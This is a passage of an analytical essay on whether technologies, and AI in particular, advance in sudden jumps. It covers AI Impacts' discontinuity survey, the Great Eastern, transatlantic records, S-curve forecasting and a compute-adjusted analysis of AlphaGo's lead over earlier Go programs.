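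If that is right, the likelihood of a jump depends on which AI trend one considers. A score on an obscure benchmark is a feature in this sense, so a jump in it would not be surprising. General usefulness at paid work is closer to performance, and companies compete hard over it. The researchers found no jumps in the three trends that came closest to measuring overall value, with costs included, but they may have missed some because those trends were the hardest to measure.

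Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the trends had at least one fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Twenty trends had a discontinuity of some kind, so about 14 in 20 of the trends that jumped also changed rate at a jump, which is the more useful figure for a forecaster who has just seen a jump. Sparse records probably explain part of this. If progress gets steeper and the next record comes several years later, the first point on the steeper line will look like a jump from the old one.

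*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) gives examples of the faster progress that can follow a change of method. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the laser was invented in 1960. Telecommunications capacity doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years after it, though the trend had no ten-year jump. Korzekwa, who worked on the survey, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the patterns in the article is mostly wrong. He names computer hardware as an exception, since its progress stayed smooth through several changes of technology.

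The faster pace may not last, either. After the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres, Egyptian builders raised the record to 146.5 metres within about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### The Great Eastern

The Great Eastern shows how much the number of jumps in the survey depends on the curve that the researchers drew through the earlier records. The iron steamship, which the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat in 1858.

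AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because the researchers had no long series for ships in general. This is a reasonable substitute, since the largest ship in the world three years before the Great Eastern was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. Under an old formula that estimates cargo capacity from length and width, the navy's Duke of Wellington of 1852 measured 3,759 tons and the Great Eastern 22,990.

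If the navy's ships were growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of the trend, or 407 years if ships are compared by weight. These estimates depend on when the exponential trend starts. The navy's record ship size rose from 2,530 tons in 1804 to 3,759 in 1852, about 0.8% a year, and at that rate the Great Eastern would have been about 210 years early.

An exponential is not the best fit, however, because the growth rate was itself rising. The researchers found that the tonnage $T$ in year $t$ follows

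$$T = \left(\frac{1}{ct+d}\right)^{1/3}$$

quite closely, where $c$ and $d$ are constants. Then $1/T^3 = ct+d$, which is a straight line sloping downwards, and it reaches zero in about 1869. A ship for which $1/T^3$ is zero would be infinitely large. On this curve, called a hyperbola, a ship of any size at all is due by 1869, so nothing that floated in 1858 could have been more than 11 years early. The Great Eastern was 11 years early by tonnage and, according to Grace, 13 or so by weight. The same curve removes all eleven of the ten-year jumps in the tonnage of the navy's own ships.

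The hyperbola fits the years before 1858 well but makes an absurd forecast for the years after 1869, so it doesn't prove that progress was smooth. Ships did not grow without limit, and according to Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, nobody built one longer than the Great Eastern until 1899. That gives a third figure, 41 years, for how long the rest of the industry took to catch up. All three figures are defensible, and a forecaster in 1857 would have had no good way to choose between the first two.

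Sempere had the same trouble with the record for travelling round the world. An aeroplane first took the overall record in 1931, 11 years ahead of trend if progress is measured in days saved and 40 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the journey time. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year ahead by the first measure and 27 years ahead by the second.

### A sample of abrupt-looking cases

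People submitted these cases to the survey because they looked abrupt. Grace acknowledges this, and so treats 32% as at best an upper limit on how often an arbitrary trend contains a large jump.

Sempere tried to do better in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, where "prior" means the probability to start from before looking at a case in detail. Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's collection of histories, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, had jumps that seemed big. About a third of AI Impacts' trends had survived a stricter look, and if the same share of these 12 did, 4 in 50 would remain, which Sempere rounded to 10%.

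Sempere measured the wait for a big jump from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever came later. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that ever has one. Combined with the chance of ever having one, this gives about a 1% chance per decade for a technology about which one knows nothing else, the same as Grace's yearly average implies. For AI, Sempere raised the figures to a 30% chance of ever having a large, clear jump and, if it has one, a 2% chance each year. These give a 5.5% chance over a decade, though Sempere described the adjustment as unprincipled.

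The judgements are rough. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) lists aviation as a "big" jump on the grounds that the Wright brothers were more analytical and capable than anybody before them, which is an opinion about people rather than a measurement. Sempere also suspected that somebody interested in discontinuities would see too many of them.

A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two projects measure different stages of a filter. AI Impacts' 32% is the share of strong candidates that contained large, clear jumps, and Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would have become strong candidates. The two projects overlapped on eight cases. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found three to be real discontinuities, all large and clear. Three in seven is 43%, which multiplied by 24% again gives about 10%.

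If an ordinary technology has a 10% chance of jumping and 32% of AI Impacts' trends jumped, the way those trends were selected inflated the survey's rates about threefold. Large jumps would then account for closer to 4% of progress than 14%, assuming jumps are as big in ordinary trends as in the selected ones.

The same reply raised a problem with broad categories. "Robotics" covers many technologies, so a jump somewhere in it is much easier to find than a jump in condoms, another item on Sempere's list. Sempere checked and found that big jumps were equally common in broad and narrow categories (24% each), but medium jumps were more common in broad ones (29% against 10%). AI is a broad category, so a jump somewhere in it is quite likely, but a jump in the part that matters for safety is much less likely. The AI Impacts researcher gave the example that a sudden gain in diagnosing cancer would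 worry nobody, while a sudden gain in predicting geopolitics might.

Another commenter thought the exercise nearly useless, because with enough hindsight and enough archives one can draw a smooth line through almost anything, and what matters is whether people at the time could react. Large ships may have developed gradually in Europe, but they arrived suddenly in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Sempere answered that the 50 judgements had not involved any such smoothing, and that if they had, the true share of big jumps would be above 24%. This answers the charge of bias but not the point about surprise, because the survey measures breaks in a trend, and a country can be overwhelmed by a technology that developed elsewhere without one.

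### Thin data, few AI cases and large budgets

Missing records can make gradual progress look like a jump. Two little-known cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts suspects that it doesn't know about the machines in between. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) raises the same problem with research on dramatic improvements. In a field that improves quickly, two data points will look like a leap if several between them are missing. The paper concludes that no known result shows a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance. That is too strong for nuclear weapons, which took explosives from about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about 4,500 times, but it is a fair criticism of many smaller cases.

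Noise can create jumps as well. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift,

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t ,$$

in which $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ a random shock that is never undone. In this model a single year's shock puts the technology $n_t/\mu$ years ahead of trend. Take two technologies whose shocks have a standard deviation of 0.1. One improves by 0.02 a year, so a ten-year jump needs a shock of 0.2, which is two standard deviations and should turn up about once in 44 years with nothing special going on. The other improves by 0.1 a year, about as fast as solar panels have been getting cheaper, and would need a shock of ten standard deviations. Slow, noisy trends will therefore fill a list of ten-year jumps, and fast ones will hardly appear in it.

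Farmer and Lafond tested their model on 53 technologies, chosen because cost data existed for them. They forecast each technology's cost using only earlier data, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Some trends broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting fail. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 points, and cost is close to the kind of overall value in which AI Impacts found no jumps. The result is reassuring about sudden changes in the price of solar panels, but less so about the first appearance of a new ability, which has no earlier price to forecast from.

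Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, the ImageNet results and the chess ratings, and neither contains a ten-year jump. Two trends are very little evidence. If AI trends had discontinuities at the overall rate of 20 in 38, there would still be a 22% chance that neither of the two had one.

Several of the jumps also seem to have come more from money and will than from a new method. Korzekwa thinks many records for ships and structures were broken mainly because someone wanted a very large one and could pay for it, using existing materials and methods. Brunel's Great Eastern was a financial failure that never filled its holds. The Paris Gun could hit a city 75 miles away but could not aim at anything smaller, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. Excluding the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern and the Paris Gun leaves seven of the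 ten events.

Whether to remove them depends on whether anybody could do the same with AI. A commenter on Sempere's estimate argued that nobody could, at least not by a noticeable amount. Large AI projects in 2020 cost around $100 million, and a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project might cost $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much. But compute in the largest training runs had been growing so quickly that the programme would have been slightly under four years ahead. That lead depends on how fast compute was growing. Ten thousand is about 13 doublings, so if compute had doubled every nine months, the programme would have been about ten years ahead.

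## How a steadily improving method can produce a sudden record

A record can jump without unusual spending or a sudden improvement in any method. This requires two methods that improve at different rates and an obstacle that temporarily keeps the faster-improving one from being used to set records.

Suppose an old method scores 60 on some test and gains 1 point a year, while a new one scores 20 and gains 8. The record is whichever score is higher. The new method closes the 40-point gap at 7 points a year, so it catches up after 40/7 = 5.7 years, when both score 65.7. From then on the record rises by 8 points a year instead of 1, but it doesn't jump at the moment the new method catches up.

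Now suppose that the new method cannot enter the contest until year 8, for some reason other than its score.

| Year | Old method | New method | Record, no obstacle | Record, entry in year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| 6 | 66 | 68 | 68 | 66 |
| 7 | 67 | 76 | 76 | 67 |
| 8 | 68 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| 9 | 69 | 92 | 92 | 92 |

In year 8 the record goes from 67 to 84. The old method would have reached 68, so the new record is 16 points higher, equal to 16 years of progress at the old rate. The new method gained 8 points that year, as it had every year before.

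More generally, let the old method gain $r$ a year and the new one $s$. If they draw level at time $t^*$ and the new method enters at a later time $T$, the discontinuity in years of progress is

$$D = \left(\frac{s}{r}-1\right)(T-t^*).$$

In the example, each year of waiting adds seven years to the jump, so waiting a little over 14 years would produce a 100-year discontinuity.

A yearly contest can make a bend in the trend look like a small jump. If the new method catches up with the old one just after one contest, the next record rises by nearly 8 points instead of 1, which puts it almost seven years ahead of trend. That is the largest apparent jump a bend can produce with these numbers. By the same reasoning, a bend on ImageNet, measured on the logarithmic scale, can look like a jump of up to 4.7 years. AlexNet's jump was 4.1 years, which is within that limit.

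Some real crossovers have been mostly bends, as the switch from copper to optical fibre was. Land-speed records changed pace sharply when jet-propelled cars arrived, from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164, yet AI Impacts found no record ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series. (Splitting the series into several lines produces four jumps, of 12 to 25 years.)

### The Atlantic as an entry threshold

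Steamships began regular passenger service across the Atlantic in the late 1830s. The crossing took more than 10 days at first and about 6 by the 1870s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial honour for the fastest liner in regular service. Between 1841 and 1909, AI Impacts found only one record that was ten years ahead of the trend, set by the steamship Oregon in 1884, and it barely met that threshold.

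Then in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the liners' record. Their flight was the 351-year jump in AI Impacts' survey.

Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 without any such leap. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the best liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, or possibly not ahead at all, since its average speed over thousands of miles would have been lower than its top speed. But early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles.

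Stopping on the way didn't help much. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic nonstop in 16 hours, another crew crossed in several hops. Their longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but the whole journey took more than ten days, about as long as on the early steamships.

Planes went from 30 miles per hour in 1903 to 122 (106 knots) in 1919, a gain of nearly 6 a year. The size of AI Impacts' discontinuity implies that liners were gaining about a quarter of a mile per hour a year. As a rough estimate from the formula, then, each year that planes lacked the necessary range added more than twenty years to the eventual jump. Range may not explain the entire wait, though. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for the crossing and suspended it during the First World War. Without the suspension, an attempt might have come sooner, in a slower plane,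 and produced a smaller discontinuity.

Ballistic missiles repeated the pattern in 1957, and with them the size of the jump was close to a matter of physics. A ballistic missile burns its engine briefly and then coasts like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. On a flat Earth without air, a missile launched at 45 degrees that lands at distance $R$ has a horizontal speed of

$$v_x = \sqrt{gR/2},$$

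where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles that comes to about 6,900 knots. No slower missile on that path can get across.

According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, a missile less than a century ahead of the trend set by aeroplanes would have travelled at under 2,314 knots and come down within 300 kilometres, far short of intercontinental range. The first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, probably averaged around 10,000 knots. It cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

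Rockets were faster than aeroplanes long before this. In 1944 a German V-2 reached a height of 174.6 kilometres. Under the same simplified physics, a rocket that can climb that high can travel twice as far along the ground, about 350 kilometres, at a horizontal speed of roughly 2,500 knots. The fastest aeroplane to cross the Atlantic in 1945 flew at 288 knots. But the rocket had only about a seventh of the range needed for the crossing, so aeroplanes kept the record for delivering a payload across the ocean for another 13 years or so.

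The telegraph faced the same obstacle. Operators used it on land well before 1858, when engineers first laid a working cable across the ocean. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. But for short messages, the cable was two thousand years ahead of trend.

Four of the ten events behind AI Impacts' large, clear jumps set records for crossing the Atlantic. An ocean is an unusually strict threshold, because a vehicle that gets nine tenths of the way across sets no record for crossing it. If thresholds like this explain so many of the survey's jumps, its average rate of jumps is probably too high for measures without one.

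### What took the place of range for learned methods

Neural networks improved for a long time before 2012 without setting records. The usual explanations are a lack of labelled data, compute and a few training techniques that keep learning from stalling in networks with many layers.

A shortage of data affects records differently from a shortage of range. A plane with too little fuel to cross doesn't appear in the crossing record at all, but a network with too little data can still enter a contest and lose. The shortage mostly lowers the new method's score, which keeps it below the old method for longer but doesn't create a leap when it catches up.

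Compute comes closer to a true threshold, because researchers will only wait so long for training to finish. A run that takes a week on a graphics card would take about four years on a processor 200 times slower. Few people would start such a run, so the method would have no score on a large problem until suitable hardware appeared, and would then get a good one almost at once. On this account, cheap graphics chips would be the equivalent of longer-range aircraft. But the ImageNet record doesn't show how a large network would have done in 2010 or 2011, or whether networks crossed the old line in 2012 or earlier.

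Steady improvement doesn't explain the jump in protein structure prediction well. A neural network had already won in 2018, so no entry condition was keeping neural networks out when AlphaFold 2 made the largest advance two years later. The method itself improved very quickly between the two contests. Chess had no sudden jump, and AlphaGo's win at Go depended partly on extra hardware.

The two-line model therefore explains planes and missiles well, and is a plausible but unproven explanation of the best-known crossover in AI. A proper test would require rerunning the methods of the time on the data and hardware of each earlier year, and plotting the scores of the losing methods as well as the winning ones.

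### Do technologies follow S-curves?

Straight lines are convenient, but a forecaster who wants to know when a weak method will overtake a strong one needs to know the shape of its future progress. The traditional answer is an S-curve. Progress is slow while researchers struggle with early problems, fast once they have solved them, and slow again as the technology nears a limit. The most common version is the logistic curve,

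$$Y_t = \frac{L}{1+a e^{-bt}},$$

in which $Y_t$ is performance at time $t$, $L$ is the upper limit, and $a$ and $b$ set the position and steepness of the curve. S-curves are still among the standard tools in the field, along with exponentials, according to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). If technologies really followed them, a crossover would be fairly easy to foresee. The old method would visibly flatten as the new one entered its steep middle section.

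Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis, who study marketing and innovation, have tested this idea since 2005. They define a technology by its scientific principle, so all incandescent bulbs count as one technology and all LEDs as another. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) followed 36 technologies in seven markets, including lighting, computer memory and printers. Most stood still for years and then improved in spurts, rather than following an S-curve. Gas-discharge lighting, for example, stagnated for so long that arc-discharge lamps overtook it, then improved enough after almost twenty years to regain the lead. The study found four cases of such repeated overtaking.

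A later paper, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), fitted several kinds of curve to data on 25 technologies, leaving out the last five years, and measured how far off each forecast of those years was. The paper's own model, Step and Wait, predicts a flat period, then a step, then another flat period. Some versions of the models also used information such as the year a technology was introduced and its number of rivals. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 means a forecast was off by a factor of about 1.2.

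| Forecast | Without extra information | With extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| No change for five years | 0.24 | – |
| Step and Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A forecast of no change for five years beat both S-curves and did far better than the exponential. This is partly because the data track the best product on sale, so they form a staircase like any list of records, and this shape favors a model made of steps. The researchers also assume that no small improvements happen between steps. Their results show that records advance in steps, but they don't establish that the underlying ability does. When the researchers measured errors as a share of the level reached, Step and Wait with extra information only tied with the exponential and the two S-curves.

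Sood and colleagues found that newer technologies tend to improve faster than older ones. If that holds generally, the newer method's line in the crossover model will often be steeper, and any delay in its entry will tend to produce a jump.

### Could somebody have seen it coming?

Grace argues that a person watching the trends could plausibly have predicted the missile jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds and the speed needed to cross an ocean was known. This is right about the size of the jump, since a physicist in 1945 could have said that the first ballistic missile to cross the Atlantic would travel at thousands of knots, whenever that happened.

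The people with the most reason to follow missile development still backed the wrong type of missile. In 1943 General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, publicly predicted a long-range weapon too fast to hear coming that could wipe out Washington. *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005) recounts that by 1946 his service had 12 guided-missile projects, some ballistic and others jet-propelled and resembling aeroplanes. The Air Force expected that winged missiles would have to come first, and when budgets shrank in 1947 it kept the winged Snark and cancelled the ballistic project that later became Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile.

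That choice was less foolish than it looks, because atomic bombs weighed five tons and a missile that flew 5,000 miles might land 75 miles from its target. General Thomas Power said in 1947 that only subsonic bombers would carry out long-range bombing for the next ten years, and the R-7 flew in August 1957, almost exactly ten years later. Progress in a different field changed the outlook. After the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, scientists expected that a one-megaton warhead could weigh as little as 1,500 pounds. The Air Force could then ask for a missile 75 feet long instead of 160, and accept misses of two or three miles. The threshold for a useful missile fell to a level that rockets could reach, which a chart of rocket speeds would not have shown.

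Winged missiles were only one alternative to ballistic ones. In most fields a forecaster has to consider many weak methods, most of which stay weak. Of the 36 technologies in Sood and Tellis's sample, 17 performed worse than the market leader when they first went on sale, and only 6 of those ever overtook it. The true odds for an unproven idea must be lower, because the sample leaves out everything that failed before reaching the market.

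Sood and Tellis built a model to predict when one technology would overtake another, using factors such as price at entry and recent improvement. They tested it by leaving out each technology in turn and forecasting it from the others. Its updated forecasts were wrong by 6.1 years on average, mostly because of false alarms about impact printers and incandescent lamps. That is respectable for events that happen once in decades, but it is longer than neural networks took to go from first winning the ImageNet contest to bringing it to an end.

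General Motors spent over a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells for cars, then had to follow Tesla into lithium-ion batteries. Sood and colleagues (2012) suggest that their model might have revealed the promise of lithium-ion in time. But the model estimated that energy stored per kilogram grew by 0.19 a year on the logarithmic scale for fuel cells and by 0.06 for galvanic cells, the category that would include lithium-ion. A manager who bet on the category with faster growth would have chosen fuel cells, as General Motors did. Lithium-ion was improving quickly within a category that was improving slowly, and only someone who had divided the technologies finely enough could have seen this.

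The same difficulty arises with learning methods. In 2011, a forecaster looking at neural networks as a whole would have seen decades of uneven results, while one looking only at networks trained on graphics chips would have had very little history to extrapolate from. A list of records wouldn't have helped either forecaster, because it leaves out any method that is behind the current best.

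## When the jump comes from a larger budget

Of the method crossovers, computer Go shows the effect of money most clearly, because DeepMind published ratings of its program AlphaGo on machines of many sizes. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a head start. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. AlphaGo's method was new, but so was the scale of its hardware and staff, and people have disagreed since 2016 about how much of the leap to credit to the method.

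### A stone a year

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and score by surrounding territory. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan upwards, and professionals have a separate dan scale. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and one amateur dan is worth about one such stone. Go programs also have Elo ratings, as chess programs do. Silver and colleagues put one amateur dan at about 230 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player wins 79% of the time.

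Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but unevenly. In a contest that ran until 2000, the best program played strong teenagers. The handicap it needed to win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't fall at all during one three-year period. Most programs were the work of one person, a pair or a university group.

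According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, faster processors barely helped Go programs between about 2000 and 2006. Chess programs get stronger by looking further ahead and scoring the positions they reach. That was harder in Go, which has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and programmers had no good formula for scoring a Go position.

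Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers took up in 2006, works without the missing formula. The program plays thousands of quick, partly random games from the current position to the end, counts how often each move leads to a win, and spends more of its later games on the moves that have done well. Many processors can share this work, so extra hardware improved play again. Grace found that doubling the computing added roughly 100 Elo points, and less at larger sizes, and that hardware plausibly accounted for about half of all progress.

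### What AlphaGo added

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network gives a probability for every legal move in a given position. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from strong amateurs' online games until it predicted the human's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of this network improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind then generated about 30 million new self-play games and used one position from each to train the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

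The search follows moves down the tree of possible games, over and over. At a position $s$ it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have gone through that move, $P$ is the policy network's probability for it, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. A move that the network rates highly gets attention early, but its bonus shrinks with every visit, so it must then earn further visits through results. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end.

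Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with its parts switched on and off, on a machine with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 8 graphics chips (GPUs). With neither network, the program rated 1,457 and left the GPUs idle. The policy network raised it to 2,416, the value network to 2,077, and the two together to 2,890. The networks therefore added 1,433 points, or about six dan, on the same machine. But training them took 50 GPUs for about a month, not counting the self-play games, which was far more than most Go programmers could afford. The effects of method and budget are hard to separate because the method turned the large budget into strength.

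The same paper gives ratings for AlphaGo on different hardware, and for its rivals.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 1 | – | 431 |
| Pachi | 16 | – | 1,298 |
| Zen | 8 | – | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | – | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

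Fan Hui's rating on this scale was 2,908. The version with 176 GPUs beat him, and the single-machine version with 8 would have been about his equal.

Extra hardware helped AlphaGo less and less. The second GPU added 557 Elo points, but going from 8 GPUs to 280, with 40 times as many CPUs, added only 278. That is about 54 points, or a quarter of a dan, for each doubling of GPUs.

The gap between AlphaGo and the other programs is harder to estimate. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against them, and a couple of extra losses would change the estimated gap by nearly 200 rating points. In handicap games, AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four stones and won 77% of the time, which suggests that it was four to five stones stronger. This is consistent with the ratings, which imply a gap of 4.2 stones.

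### Ahead of which trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that published Grace's survey, wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes his later argument that AlphaGo broke the trend while adding very little that was new to AI. If he is right, AI capabilities can jump even when the ingredients of AI improve smoothly.

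Yudkowsky cited the DeepMind paper for the figure of a decade. The paper reports that people had thought the feat at least a decade away, which is a claim about forecasts rather than the trend. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022, *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*). Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, expected about another ten years.

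Other forecasts of superhuman Go were much closer. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, a specialist in game-playing AI, predicted it would take five years at most. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, more than thirty years after programs passed human beginners. So the people who extrapolated from the data did better than those who relied on their sense of how hard the game was.

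Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argued soon after the Fan Hui match that nobody could say whether AlphaGo was off trend without accounting for the resources that went into it. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, when one or two had been normal, and AlphaGo used far more hardware than any earlier Go program. The published comparison also left out the newest rival programs, which had begun to use neural networks. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on a public server, a rank above Crazy Stone's. On DeepMind's scale, that would put it roughly level with AlphaGo running on a single GPU.

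Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who has long argued with Yudkowsky about whether general AI will arrive suddenly, thought that people overestimated AlphaGo's jump. Go programs had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012 and were gaining a stone a year. He estimated that the 2015 version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the 2012 programs and that one of those stones came from hardware, which put it only slightly ahead of the trend.

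Christiano was less dismissive of AlphaGo's later versions. DeepMind (2017) gave Elo ratings of roughly 3,100 for the version that beat Fan Hui, 3,700 for the one that beat Lee, 4,800 for Master, and over 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play. That is a gain of about a thousand points a year, over four times the old pace. Christiano put AlphaGo Zero some 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the earlier trend. After allowing for hardware and for the way self-play inflates ratings, he estimated that it was about ten years ahead.

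The two men are close on the number for the final version. Budget also explains less of that jump, at least for the hardware used during play. The version that beat Lee used 48 of Google's own AI chips, and AlphaGo Zero, which beat that version by 100 games to nil, used four.

Part of the disagreement about the first version of AlphaGo comes from different ways of converting Fan Hui's strength to amateur ranks. Crazy Stone was ranked 6 dan. On DeepMind's Elo scale, Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, was 979 points stronger, or 4.3 amateur dan. Computer-go.info instead treats a 2-dan professional as equal to an amateur of 6⅔ dan, which puts him less than one stone above Crazy Stone. If programs improved by one stone a year, those of 2015 were about four years from beating him by the first conversion and less than one year by the second.

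### Adjusting the trend for what went in

Brundage's complaint can be turned into a calculation. Suppose that a program's rating $E$ depends on its computing power $C$ and on the year $t$:

$$E_t = a + h\log_2 C_t + s\,t .$$

Here $h$ is the gain from doubling the hardware, and $s$ is the yearly gain from better software on fixed hardware. If the field normally doubles its computing $g$ times a year, the ordinary trend is $r = hg + s$. A new record that comes $\Delta t$ years after the last one, and beats it by $\Delta E$ points, is then ahead of the software trend by

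$$D = \frac{\Delta E - h\log_2(C_1/C_0)}{s} - \Delta t .$$

With one stone a year, $r$ is about 230 points. If hardware supplied half of that, as Grace estimated, $s$ is about 115.

Before any adjustment, AlphaGo on its cluster rated 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, which is 5.3 years of progress at 230 points a year. Silver and colleagues tested the 2015 edition of Crazy Stone, so $\Delta t$ is less than a year and can be ignored. That makes AlphaGo about five years early, half of Yudkowsky's figure.

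To remove the effect of hardware from the jump, one can replace the cluster with a smaller machine from DeepMind's own tests. The jump should then be divided by a yearly rate that also excludes hardware, which is lower than 230 because that figure includes the gain from faster computers.

| AlphaGo version | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years at 230 a year | Years at 115 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 176 GPUs | 1,211 | 5.3 | – |
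| 8 GPUs | 961 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 2 GPUs | 809 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 1 GPU | 252 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The last column is the consistent one, and AlphaGo still stands out in it. Its software was more than eight years ahead on eight GPUs and about two years ahead on one. The single-GPU figure may understate its lead, because the team kept the number of parallel searches it had tuned for eight GPUs.

We can also scale up the old program. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and AlphaGo's cluster had 1,202, a little over five doublings. At 100 points per doubling, the same cluster would have lifted Crazy Stone to about 2,450, leaving AlphaGo 690 points and six years ahead. Returns diminish, so this probably overestimates Crazy Stone's rating.

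None of these estimates allows for training or team size, since nobody has measured how a Go program improves with staff. The gains attributed to the method therefore include everything that money bought outside the match hardware. Brundage was right that the size of the departure from an adjusted trend was unclear, but most ways of calculating it leave several years of progress that match hardware doesn't explain.

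### What later board-game studies found

Thompson and colleagues collected 104 data points on Go programs and their computing power. A tenfold increase in computing went with a gain of 246 points, and differences in computing explained 49% of the variation in strength. In chess the gain was almost the same, but computing explained 88%. The Go programs improved by an average of 84 points a year on the European Go Federation's ratings. Amateur dan grades are 100 points apart on that scale, so 84 points is close to Grace's one stone and can't be compared directly with the figure of 230. Dividing AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead by 84 would give 14 years, but this would be wrong because the two numbers are on different scales.

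That study is correlational, and programs on bigger computers usually had better software too. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, avoided this problem by holding the method fixed. Jones trained about 200 networks by self-play on the board game Hex, using boards from 3×3 to 9×9. For each board size, only network size and training length varied. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, up to perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three.

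Strength never spiked, though Jones had wondered whether it would, as if a network had suddenly learned a key idea. Results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones, and the study took only about 500 GPU-hours of training. But each curve began with a flat stretch in which training brought no improvement over random play, and the compute needed to get past it grew fourfold with each step up in board size. Someone who had tried only small budgets on a large board would have concluded that the method didn't work.

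*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found the same logarithmic pattern in Connect Four and Pentago. These results make a budget-driven jump look predictable. If strength rises smoothly with compute, a few small experiments show roughly what a newcomer with a large budget would achieve. But the experiments all use one family of methods, so they can't show what happens when a field moves from tree search alone to tree search with neural networks.

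Jones also found that ten times more compute in training could replace about fifteen times more during play. Adjusting only for the hardware used in the match, as above, can therefore miss much of the spending.

### Overhang

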